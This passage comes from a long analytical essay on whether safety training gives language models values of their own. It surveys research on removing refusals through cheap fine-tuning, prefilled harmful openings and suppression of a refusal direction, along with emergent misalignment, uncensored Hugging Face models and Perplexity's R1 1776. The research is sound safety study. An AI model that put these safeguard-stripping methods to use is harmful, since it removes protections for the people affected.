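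The Pentagon could argue that elected governments and their officials should decide how to defend a country. Amodei agrees that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and Anthropic later said that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The Pentagon was not persuaded, and in March 2026 it formally declared the use of Claude in its systems a supply chain risk and ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

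On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk, and it accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of that risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November, Morse (2026) judged that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

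By van de Poel's definition, a contract term can be one of the components that give a system its values. If Anthropic had given in, the system could have lost a value without any change to Claude's weights. Fine-tuning can't remove a clause from a contract, but a powerful customer can press for its removal or buy from someone else. The government's worry about Anthropic's influence also would not arise with an open release. An army that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would not need assurances from the publisher, and the publisher could not get any from the army.

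### Two copies on one laptop

Some scholars hold that technology and society produce each other, a view known as co-production, and that values change in the process. They reject the idea that people put values into objects. Kudina and van de Poel accept a version of co-production. They argue that values guide people through difficult situations, but that people also form and revise their values by living with technology.

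The critics go further and argue that a program, being a string of ones and zeros, cannot contain a value. They define a value as something that people consider important, and they hold that its meaning is always open to argument, as the long disputes over privacy show. In their view, people attribute values to a program because of its effects, which depend on much besides the program.

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, for example, studied how a social network distributed a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and technology. Fewer women than men saw it, although the program that distributed it was not coded to prefer men. The program ran an auction for each user's attention, and young women cost more to reach because advertisers of other products were bidding for them.

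The critics also discuss Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down rockets. If attackers find a tactic that gets rockets through, the system protects fewer lives although its code is unchanged, and it would be odd to say that the code no longer embodies the value of protecting lives. A jailbreak poses the same problem. Van de Poel can answer that the system still embodies the value but now fails to realize it in some conditions. The critics are still right that an account of the code alone would leave out what happened.

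The uncensored copy is harder to explain for people who hold this view. One person could run the company's assistant and the stranger's copy on the same laptop, with no filters or standing instructions, and ask both what dose of a sedative is lethal. Because the software may choose words partly by chance, the person would repeat the question a few hundred times. If the assistant nearly always refuses and the copy nearly always answers, the user, the law and the wider society can't explain the difference, because they are the same for both and only the weights differ.

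The same test gives the opposite result for the advertisement. Two copies of the auction program would presumably have favoured men equally in the same market, but a copy in a market where men and women cost the same to reach might have favoured neither.

Critics can still say that people produced the difference between the two models, through the company's rules, its raters' judgements and the stranger's choice of training examples. They can also say that people decide what to call it. A school may see caution where a doctor sees obstruction, and the difference may hardly matter in a hospital with good checks. If a value is something that people hold important, then neither file contains one, and "the model's caution" is shorthand for a tendency to refuse that people have reason to want in some settings. But only one of the files has that tendency, and the critics can't explain this by describing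 the society in which the laptop is used.

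## How deeply safety training changes a model

The company's assistant and the stranger's copy behave differently on the same laptop because their weights differ, and the size of that difference is relevant to how much the stranger removed. If safety training changes a model only slightly, it should be possible to remove the model's caution without affecting anything else, like unbolting an armrest from a bench. But if the training ties caution to honesty, fairness and much else the model does, removing caution should disturb those things too.

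Kroes and van de Poel's definition does not specify how deeply training must change a model, so it would allow either a shallow or a deep change. But the argument that caution is not the model's own depends on how easily and how selectively people can remove it, and experiments can test both.

### Ten examples for under twenty cents

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with about seven billion weights. They assembled 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The rates below are the share of answers that scored 5, before and after fine-tuning.

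| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca, a harmless collection of instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another harmless collection | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because the researchers used different standing instructions with different data.)

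Developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training, but this harmful set had only ten, and training GPT-3.5 Turbo on it cost less than $0.20. None of the ten appeared in the test, so the models had learned something more general than ten answers. OpenAI's checks on training data did not stop the experiment. A different set of ten examples contained nothing toxic, and none of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged it, but training on it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from zero to 87.3%.

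The harmless datasets did less damage, but they matter more to the hospital, which isn't trying to weaken the model's safeguards. The damage depends on the model and the task. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models to summarize chat conversations, a task similar to turning dictation into notes. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 1.8% to 2.0% for Gemma, a Google model of similar size. Fine-tuning on school math problems had little effect on that share for either model.

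Both 2023 models are now long out of date, and companies that sell fine-tuning have tightened their checks or, like OpenAI, begun to withdraw the service. But people who have a model's weights can still remove its safeguards with little effort. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes.

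Training on harmless data can still erode a model's safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model, rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. When the Llama model was first given extra safety training until it gave no harmful answers, its rate still rose to 59.6% or 85.7% afterwards, depending on the amount of extra training.

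These figures look worse than those from 2023, but the training was harsher. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0, so the model lost a good deal besides its refusals. With LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, training on 100 examples lowered the rate to 2.4%, but training on 5,000 raised it to 44.8%. A hospital that used LoRA could therefore keep most of the assistant's refusals when training on a few examples and still lose many of them when training on thousands. Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models behave the same way.

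So safety training is easy to remove, at least in small models. But it did change the model's behavior. The base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions, while the safety-trained version gave none. Meta's training caused that difference, so it meets the condition van de Poel expresses with "because".

### The first few words of an answer

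Qi, Panda and colleagues traced much of this fragility to the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base model's answers with the opening words of a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. The base model had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve a lot by teaching a model only how to start one.

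The arithmetic is simple. Let *h* be a harmful answer to the request *x*, with first token *h*₁ and remainder *h*ᵣ. Then

p(*h* | *x*) = p(*h*₁ | *x*) × p(*h*ᵣ | *x*, *h*₁).

If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero even when the second factor is one. The harmful answer then never appears in ordinary use, but the model would still complete it if something else supplied *h*₁.

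To see whether real models were like this, the researchers compared safety-trained models with their base versions at each token of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' probabilities for the next token differ. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had mainly changed how the models began their answers. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful text 42.1% of the time. With forty tokens supplied, the rate was 57.0%.

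Fine-tuning changes the same few opening tokens most. During training on 100 harmful examples, the share of the model's responses that were harmful rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The researchers then repeated the training with a heavy penalty on changes to the first five tokens and a light one on the rest. The rate ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. Limiting changes to the opening tokens nearly prevented the collapse in safety, which is good evidence that those changes cause it.

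This shallowness comes from how developers train models. People who write sample answers don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful reply, and reinforcement learning can rarely penalize text that a model almost never produces. When the researchers added examples of such refusals, Llama's rate after five supplied tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, with little loss of usefulness. Harmful fine-tuning still worked on the improved model, though often less well. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that teaching safety in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method, including deep into the answer. Deeper safety training may make a model less flexible. In *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, O'Regan (2025) quotes Peter Henderson, one of the Princeton researchers, calling the choice between depth and flexibility "a careful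 balancing act".

A refusal that depends on its first words can still embody caution, as a lock can embody security although it works only at the door. What these experiments do undermine is any claim that the models of 2024 had caution running through everything they wrote. (Millière's charge of shallowness is a different one, that models cannot weigh conflicting norms.)

### A direction for refusal

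Each layer of a language model turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers can treat a recurring pattern in these numbers as a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and strengthen or weaken it. Arditi and colleagues found a direction that governs refusal (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). When they suppressed it, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests too.

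This result comes closest to showing that refusal can be detached from a model, but later work has complicated it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found that they correspond to distinct directions. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks that a model cannot do. Yet strengthening any of these directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, so the directions seem to control the same behavior.

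Recognizing harm is also separate from refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for each inside the model and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the sign of harm remains. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this sign became clearer as a harmful answer went on, even though the model kept writing.

A model that recognizes danger and helps anyway is like a smoke alarm with a cut wire, which still detects smoke but doesn't wake anyone. If caution means protecting people, the model no longer has it. The company may not have created the model's ability to recognize danger, because a base model needs some way of telling dangerous requests from harmless ones to predict how people respond to them. Safety training may have mostly connected that ability to the model's behavior.

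### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, look instead at the order and amount of training. They say that models are elastic, meaning that after a disturbance they tend to return towards what they learned in pretraining.

Ji and colleagues measure how closely a model still fits a kind of text by how well it compresses that text, since a model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. They found that further training changes this compression rate more when the original data set is smaller. If the change is inversely proportional to the size of the data set, and pretraining used a thousand times as much text as safety training, then further training would change the rate for the safety examples about a thousand times as much as the rate for the pretraining text. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more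 pretraining data, which suggests that scale alone will not make refusals last.

The theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed. The researchers did not follow the effect through a model's entire training because of the cost, and they could not say how much data it takes for elasticity to appear.

Elasticity alone doesn't explain why the stranger's copy remains a good assistant, because instruction-following also comes from post-training and should fade along with the refusals. It probably survives because fine-tuning examples are usually instructions with helpful answers, which reinforce answering but not refusing. On this account, caution is vulnerable because it is a small, late addition to the model. Its vulnerability therefore doesn't show that it occupies a separate part of the model.

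### A path that bends

Fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's safety training, which is surprising geometrically. One can picture a model's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and fine-tuning as moving that point. Safety appears to depend on only a few directions in this space. A random movement in *n* dimensions has on average only *d*/*n* of its squared length in any particular *d* of them. With 100 sensitive directions and seven billion weights, that is one part in 70 million, so training on mathematics problems should almost never move the weights much in the directions that affect safety.

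Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that it does miss at first, but that the path then bends. Their explanation needs three conditions:

1. Safe behaviour is sensitive to a small number of directions, and even a short movement along them does a lot of damage.
2. The new training starts out almost at right angles to those directions.
3. The curvature of the new task bends the path into them, with at least a certain strength, *γ*.

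A car can set off parallel to a cliff and still go over the edge if the road curves. The bend acts as an acceleration, so the distance travelled into the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of the training time *t*, as it does for a falling stone. The damage grows with the square of that distance, because the model starts at the best point for safety, where the ground is flat, and the slope steepens as it moves away. Squaring *t*² gives the fourth power:

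damage ≥ *c* × *λ* × *γ*² × *t*⁴.

Damage means the fall in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal safe answers. *λ* measures how sharply safety declines in the sensitive directions, and *c* is a constant. With steps of a fixed size, the bound grows with the fourth power of the number of steps, so doubling the steps multiplies it by 16. The bound is a lower limit on early damage, so actual damage may be greater and need not grow at the same rate.

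The proof assumes that the original model already gives ideal safe answers, although Springer and colleagues say a weaker condition would be enough. It also assumes that training is a smooth, continuous movement that stays close to its starting point, and that the initial overlap with the sensitive directions is small enough to ignore. Most importantly, it assumes the three conditions, so the damage that Springer and colleagues call "inevitable" follows only where those conditions hold.

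Their experiments test part of this. In two small models, with 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights, they found that a few directions dominate, as the first condition requires. They also scored how far each fine-tuning run had moved the weights along those directions. When they trained all the weights, the score separated most of the damaging data sets from the harmless ones, but it did not work well for the lighter LoRA method. Calculating the curvature took too much computation, so neither the third condition nor the fourth power has been tested directly. Springer and colleagues say that every fine-tuning run made the models more harmful, but their figures include exceptions. After LoRA training on two of the harmless data sets, the Llama model's average harmfulness was 1.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.11 before.

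Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked how a model lost its safety training during fine-tuning. They trained a copy of a model on harmful answers and called the direction its weights moved the danger direction. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples, and its weights drifted steadily in the danger direction. The model's safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0 during the fastest part of the drift, then dropped below 1.0 as the drift slowed. The late collapse fits the idea that damage grows faster than distance, but the fast early drift towards danger fits the second condition less well. The two studies define their directions differently, though, and neither refutes the other.

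If the geometric account is right, a model's caution occupies only a few directions, as a thin layer would, but ordinary learning also changes the model along those directions.

### A disturbed route to refusal

Guo and colleagues attribute the same erosion to changes near the network's output. In their view, pretraining gives a model internal signals that a request is harmful, and safety training connects those signals to refusal. Harmless fine-tuning leaves the signals in place but disrupts the last part of that connection.

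They first ruled out the simpler explanation that a few unlucky examples in the harmless data cause the damage by pushing directly against safety. When they used the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety by one measure, the Llama model's rate of harmful answers still reached 52.7%. With 100 random examples it reached 76.2%, so conflict made the damage worse but wasn't necessary for it.

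They then measured the network's signals layer by layer. After the harmless training, the signal for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the signal for compliance words rose earlier and went higher. Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the last layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, so copying them would carry over the difference wherever in the network it arose.

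After training on 100 harmless examples had raised the rate of harmful answers, ten safety examples brought it back to zero. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Even without further training, starting the answer with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version that had received the most safety training. Guo and colleagues infer that the model had kept what it learned about safety, since an apology adds no knowledge.

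But the opening words of a refusal had almost as strong an effect on the Llama 2 base model, which never had any safety training. Whatever survived may therefore have come from pretraining. A useful control would give the same ten examples to a base model that follows instructions but has never learned to refuse. If ten were enough to make that model refuse too, the quick repair would show only that refusing is easy to teach.

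Easy repair is good news for the hospital whichever explanation is right. If a few dozen examples are enough, a company that tells its users to test a fine-tuned model and restore lost refusals is asking for less work than they might expect.

### Narrow training with broad effects

All of these mechanisms concern refusal. Studies of other behaviour give more support to the idea that a model's values hang together.

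In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, could make it behave badly on subjects the examples never mentioned. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It suggests that a model's good conduct in different areas is connected, because otherwise training on insecure code should have harmed only its programming.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven, with the model going wrong on some test questions far more than on others. The original model's activations, recorded before the narrow training, partly predicted which questions these were, so the pattern of damage depends to some extent on how the model was already organized. The researchers also tried different training schedules to see if a model could learn the narrow lesson equally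 well and behave better elsewhere, but found no strong case.

Springer and colleagues trained the three-billion-weight Llama model on bad medical advice, then gave it 520 harmful requests from a general test. The average harmfulness of its responses rose from 1.11 to 3.65 out of 5. Training on risky financial advice raised it to 3.82 and explicitly harmful data to 4.51, but 100 mathematics problems raised it only to 1.38, so the content of the examples clearly mattered for this model. Content seemed to matter less for the smaller Qwen model, whose average rose from 1.24 to 3.42 after the mathematics problems and to 3.86 after bad medical advice.

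A test made of harmful requests cannot show whether a model with such scores has acquired bad values or has only stopped refusing. Removing the armrest from a bench similarly lets people lie on it without making the bench dangerous. The most important evidence is therefore misconduct that nobody requested, such as a dishonest answer to an innocent question, because it is hard to explain if safety training added only a thin layer of refusals.

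Springer and colleagues discuss one proposed explanation, that narrow training shifts the "persona" in which a model writes. A novelist who learns that a character sells quack remedies will probably also make him lie to his wife. If models fill in a character in a similar way, their values are linked because people's values are linked in the text the models learned from. Caution in the company's assistant would then be part of a larger pattern that is fairly easy to replace with another.

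### Values that move together

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, instead studied the effects of adding values. They took existing collections of paired answers, in which people or models had marked the better answer in each pair, and sorted them by the values each answer expressed. For each of 15 values, they trained eight versions of open-weight models to prefer the answers that expressed it.

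Training a model for one value also increased related values. Models trained for justice expressed more fairness, and those trained for empathy expressed more understanding. Models refused harmful requests more often after training for empathy or honesty, and less often after training for violence or deception. Training for creativity reduced refusals the most. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. Training for any of the values also had the unrequested effect of making models sound more human and more inclined to validate the user.

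Some of these results are less surprising than they sound, because justice and fairness are close in meaning and another language model did the labelling. The results on refusal come from models that had both the special training and an instruction to express the value. For Mistral's assistant model, training alone raised the share of answers that expressed the intended value from 2.8% to 4.5%, while the instruction alone raised it to 42.9%. So the instruction may account for much of the shift in refusals. The study is good evidence that a model's values are connected when it expresses them, but weaker evidence that training one value into the weights changes others.

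Training and instructions may work in fairly similar ways inside a model. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) compared the two using ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, power and tradition. For each value, the researchers looked for the direction in the model's activations that set apart answers expressing it, once without any special instruction and once with an instruction to prioritize the value.

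The two directions partly overlapped, and the overlap seemed to represent the meaning of the value. Schwartz arranges his values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The shared directions roughly reproduced that circle. Directions found in English also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean.

Han and colleagues then removed the overlap between the two directions and tested what remained of each. Strengthening the uninstructed direction had raised a model's scores on a six-point values questionnaire by an average of 1.74 points, but after the removal the increase was only 0.47. For the instructed direction, the increase fell from 2.21 points to 1.62. Part of what remained of the instructed direction was related to obeying instructions in general, and strengthening that part made models comply with harmful requests far more often.

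This is evidence against the idea that a model stores trained values separately. Caution was not among the ten values, but if it works like them, the company's training drew on concepts that the model also uses to play a role on request. Removing those concepts would damage the model's understanding of benevolence. The finding also challenges the view that training gives a model a deeper kind of values than a prompt can, because so little of the trained direction's effect was unique to it.

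### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, that a model's good grasp of values may itself be a weakness. To train a model to behave well, developers have to give it a sharper distinction between good and bad. Once the model represents that distinction clearly and separately from everything else, someone can reverse it without changing the model's other abilities.

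West and Aydin expect that people could exploit the weakness in several ways. Those with access to a model's internal signals might shift them along the line between good and bad. Others might use prompts to push the model into an opposite character, or have a second model rewrite its answers to express different values. Rewriting the answers leaves the original model unchanged, so improving its weights would not prevent it.

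The refusal direction fits well with West and Aydin's argument that better alignment "may" make a model easier to subvert. Nobody has yet shown that it generally does, and the evidence is mixed. In Guo and colleagues' tests, Qwen models with extra safety training did slightly worse after harmless fine-tuning than the model without it (67.5% and 72.4%, against 63.6%). With Llama, the version with the most extra training did better than the ordinary one. Training Llama 2 to recover when a response starts badly also made it harder to jailbreak.

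Their argument suggests that safety training can be both "thin" and "entangled". If a model has something like a single distinction between good and bad conduct, a small change could remove its refusals, but it would be hard to do that without also damaging other traits, such as its honesty.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers can test how deeply safety training changes a model by removing its refusals and measuring the rest of its behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful examples is a poor way to remove refusals because the examples also teach bad conduct. If the model then became dishonest, nobody could tell whether the cause was the loss of refusals or the examples themselves. Suppressing the refusal direction in the model's activations avoids this problem because it involves no further training.

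Researchers would train two assistants from the same base model, one only to refuse harmful requests and the other to be cautious in many ways, such as warning people about dangers they hadn't mentioned and admitting uncertainty about a dose. After suppressing refusal equally in both, they would give the assistants tasks that involve no harmful requests and record how often each one deceives, flatters, hides its mistakes or leaves out a needed warning. As a control, they would suppress an unrelated direction by the same amount, because any interference might make a model somewhat worse. Ordinary tests of ability would show whether a model had simply become less competent.

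If refusals are a thin layer, both assistants should stop refusing but otherwise behave like their controls. If values are entangled, both should also become less honest and give fewer unrequested warnings, and these declines should be larger in the assistant with the broader training. Restoring the refusals with a few examples would be a further check, because entangled values should recover together.

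If safety training adds only a thin layer to a model, a stranger who removes it would remove only what the company added. If the training is entangled with the model's other behavior, removing it would be worse for the stranger's customers, because the model would also be more likely to lie to them.

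## What people turn open-weight models into

Many real people, like the stranger in the invented case, publish uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model files, where anyone can download them. This is a stable use in Ihde's sense if people do it regularly, can count on the result and have fitted it into other things they do, whatever the original models' publishers intended. Otherwise, it may be an occasional misuse from which we can conclude little about open-weight models in general.

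### Three counts

Nobody keeps a register of uncensored models, so researchers have to search for them. Lin, Li and colleagues did so as part of a study of cybercrime, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025). Two other surveys are Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) and the most recent, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). All three counted repositories on Hugging Face, most of which hold a single model.

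| Study | How it found models | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Mapped how 17,104 models descend from one another and from data sets, then inferred which lack safeguards from 1,218 known cases | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" | All matches up to September 2025, copies included | 8,608 |
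| 10a Labs | Searched for 55 terms, checked 15 known producers and had GPT-5 sort the results | Originals and compressed copies, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies |

Lin and colleagues count the most models, 11,598, partly because their definition of "uncensored" includes models that were never trained to be cautious. One of these is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model from the French company Mistral that had been downloaded more than 19 million times. The researchers checked a random sample of 84 models and found that all of them were uncensored.

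Sokhansanj's search word "roleplay" can match models tuned for writing fiction as well as models that someone has modified to remove refusals. The total of 8,608 repositories also includes compressed copies, which store each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. One account held 1,593 of the repositories, and 10a Labs lists it as the largest maker of compressed copies.

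The 3,471 originals are therefore the best estimate of how often someone has removed a model's refusals and published the result. The estimate is rough because GPT-5 sorted the repositories in one pass and nobody checked the results by hand. Producers published about 89 originals a month until a tool that automates the removal of refusals came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

These numbers are small compared with the rest of the site. Hugging Face held more than two million models when Sokhansanj counted, so the 8,608 were at most about 0.4% of them. Lin and colleagues' broader total is about 1.7% of the 700,000 language models there in June 2024. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the modified models, though figures were missing for about a tenth of the repositories. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model from Alibaba, had 38.4 million by itself. None of the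 studies gives total downloads for the site, so the modified models' exact share of downloads is unknown, but it must be small.

### Producers, copyists and customers

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original. Most (61%) had published only one, while 22 accounts had published 31% of the originals. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. The largest of these accounts takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions about them. Downloads are also concentrated. In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts supplied 60.6% of downloads and twenty supplied 85.8%.

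According to 10a Labs, uncensored models are so hard to get rid of because people copy them. The second-largest copyist has disappeared from Hugging Face since the data were collected, but copies of its files remain elsewhere. It is less clear how much people use the compressed copies. Sokhansanj found that compressed files made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, which suggests that most of them go unused. Yet the largest copyist alone accounted for 21.5% of downloads in the same data. Sokhansanj identified compressed files from labels rather than from the files themselves, and the labels probably missed many of them.

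Software built on these models is better evidence of use. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 programs that include or recommend an uncensored model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were programs for processing documents. The number of new programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the automated removal tool appeared, when downloaded models were becoming easier to install, so easier installation seems to have influenced programmers more than the supply of uncensored models did.

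Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored one from the maker of the Dolphin models, which 30% of the GitHub programs use. Other people then published 73 repackaged versions of the commissioned model.

Stripping refusals out of open-weight models is a stable use, with regular suppliers, a request service, software that depends on it and paying customers. Judging by the number of files and downloads, it is not the dominant use. It fits Klenk's theory awkwardly because it is routine for about a thousand producers but very unusual among everything people do with model files.

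### R1 1776

Some people retrain a model because they object to its politics. Users of DeepSeek's R1 soon noticed that it avoided certain questions about China. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored but three other models treated as harmless. R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of these cases. In the rest it gave a stock answer favourable to China, for example that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

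Perplexity, an American company known for its AI search engine, responded with *R1 1776*, a retrained version whose name recalls the year of American independence. On the model's page, Perplexity states that it trained R1 further to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship, and that the new model gives "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". The company tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and other language models as judges. It reports that the model's mathematics and reasoning remained as good as the original's.

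Independent tests partly support this account. Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 all 10,030 prompts, and it censored none of them. For 600 of the prompts, they also compared its answers with ones they got from the original R1 by jailbreaking it. Two OpenAI models judged which answer in each pair was more accurate. One chose the original R1's answer in 62.5% of cases and the other in 58.2%. For instance, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen Square in 1989, which one judge marked as false.

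The judges may have made mistakes too, and the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing Perplexity's method with their own. But the result still suggests that a model can stop avoiding a question without becoming a reliable source on it.

Perplexity also made a smaller version with 70 billion weights. Meta trained the original Llama model, DeepSeek trained it further to reason like R1, and Perplexity then trained it to drop the Chinese political refusals. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that the uncompressed version answered questions on all the Chinese political topics they tried. When they compressed it, it again refused questions on ten groups of those topics. An engineer at Perplexity confirmed that the company's paid service had been running a compressed version, and the company had fixed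 the problem by 8 April 2025.

Rounding off the weights to compress the model restored the refusals without anyone intending it, so Perplexity's change was fragile, much as safety training is. The compressed model also kept refusing requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm, so Perplexity had removed one set of norms without removing all of them.

It is harder to say whether the result is "unbiased". *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the original R1 with several other models on 100 sensitive questions about China and 100 about the United States. R1's answers stood out from the other models' answers on China but not on the United States. A version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not stand out on either country, so models sold under the same name can differ in their politics. But most of the comparison models were Western, and agreeing with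 them does not mean a model has no point of view. The auditors also note that a different set of models could give different results.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) draws a similar lesson from R1. It argues that the same model can support several sets of norms, and that R1's censorship was neither "a thin detachable mask on a neutral core" nor a permanent essence. This is close to what Ihde said about clocks and sardine cans. The point that there is no neutral core matters most here, because people who remove a model's values often describe the result as having no values.

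### Four uses compared

Rosenberger's variational cross-examination is a method for finding what keeps one use of a technology established and excludes the others. It can also be used to compare four uses of a downloadable model: the original assistant, the hospital's note-taker, an uncensored copy, and a copy altered to give different political answers, such as R1 1776.

Their users differ in how much refusal they tolerate. The assistant's customers put up with an occasional refusal, but the hospital's doctors and the stranger's customers do not. Someone who picks R1 1776 may be content with a model that won't help with fraud, as long as it will discuss Tiananmen Square.

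Each version also relies on different people and institutions outside the model. The company's filters back up the assistant, and the hospital's pharmacists back up the note-taker. An uncensored copy depends on the people who compress it, the sites that host it and the chat programs that install it. Chinese law supported R1's original answers, but while it binds DeepSeek, it has little hold over an American company with a downloaded copy. The setting can greatly affect how a model responds even when its weights stay the same. Naseh and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts when they ran it themselves, but was much stricter on its official website.

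Larger models also take more resources to alter. Individuals can remove the refusals from small models, and 41% of the uncensored models and copies that 10a Labs found have between three and eight billion weights. The full R1 has 671 billion, and Naseh and colleagues consider retraining a model of that size beyond the means of academic researchers. This may help explain why hobbyists produce many uncensored models, while a company made R1 1776.

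The comparison is weakest for specialist versions like the note-taker, because none of the three counts covers them. A hospital has little reason to publish a model trained on patients' notes, so harmless adaptations may be far more common than public files suggest. Uncensored models may be less common than those files suggest, because their makers want other people to find them.

### What the modifiers say

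In *uncensored models* (2023), Eric Hartford gives one of the best-known defences of uncensoring models. He was defending his own work, the Dolphin models, which have since become some of the most widely used of their kind. One of his arguments is about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." His toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, so he sees no reason why a model on his own machine should decide whether to answer him.

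This is a good argument against letting a distant company decide what a doctor may write in a note. It is less convincing when the answer affects someone else. If a husband asks how much sedative would kill his wife, her interests count even though she doesn't own the computer. Owning a knife doesn't entitle anyone to cut whatever they like, either. Hartford's argument supports a right to modify a model for oneself better than it supports distributing the modified model to thousands of strangers, although he could reply that each of them owns a computer too.

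Hartford also argues that people need an "unaligned" model as a foundation to build their own values on. A religious school and a crime novelist might want different limits, and each could add them to a model that came with none. This is sensible in practice, since they wouldn't have to remove someone else's limits first. But Hartford wants an unaligned model that follows instructions, and developers have to train a model to do that, so the foundation already has obedience built into it.

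The people who modify these models present themselves as having values. Cognitive Computations, a group Hartford founded, lists integrity, curiosity and freedom among its core values, along with "The Right to Keep and Bear Computations", a play on the American right to bear arms. By van de Poel's definition, a copy built to give users more control can embody that value, so its maker has replaced caution with another value. Perplexity gives accuracy as its reason instead, and it kept much more of the original model.

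### Documented harms

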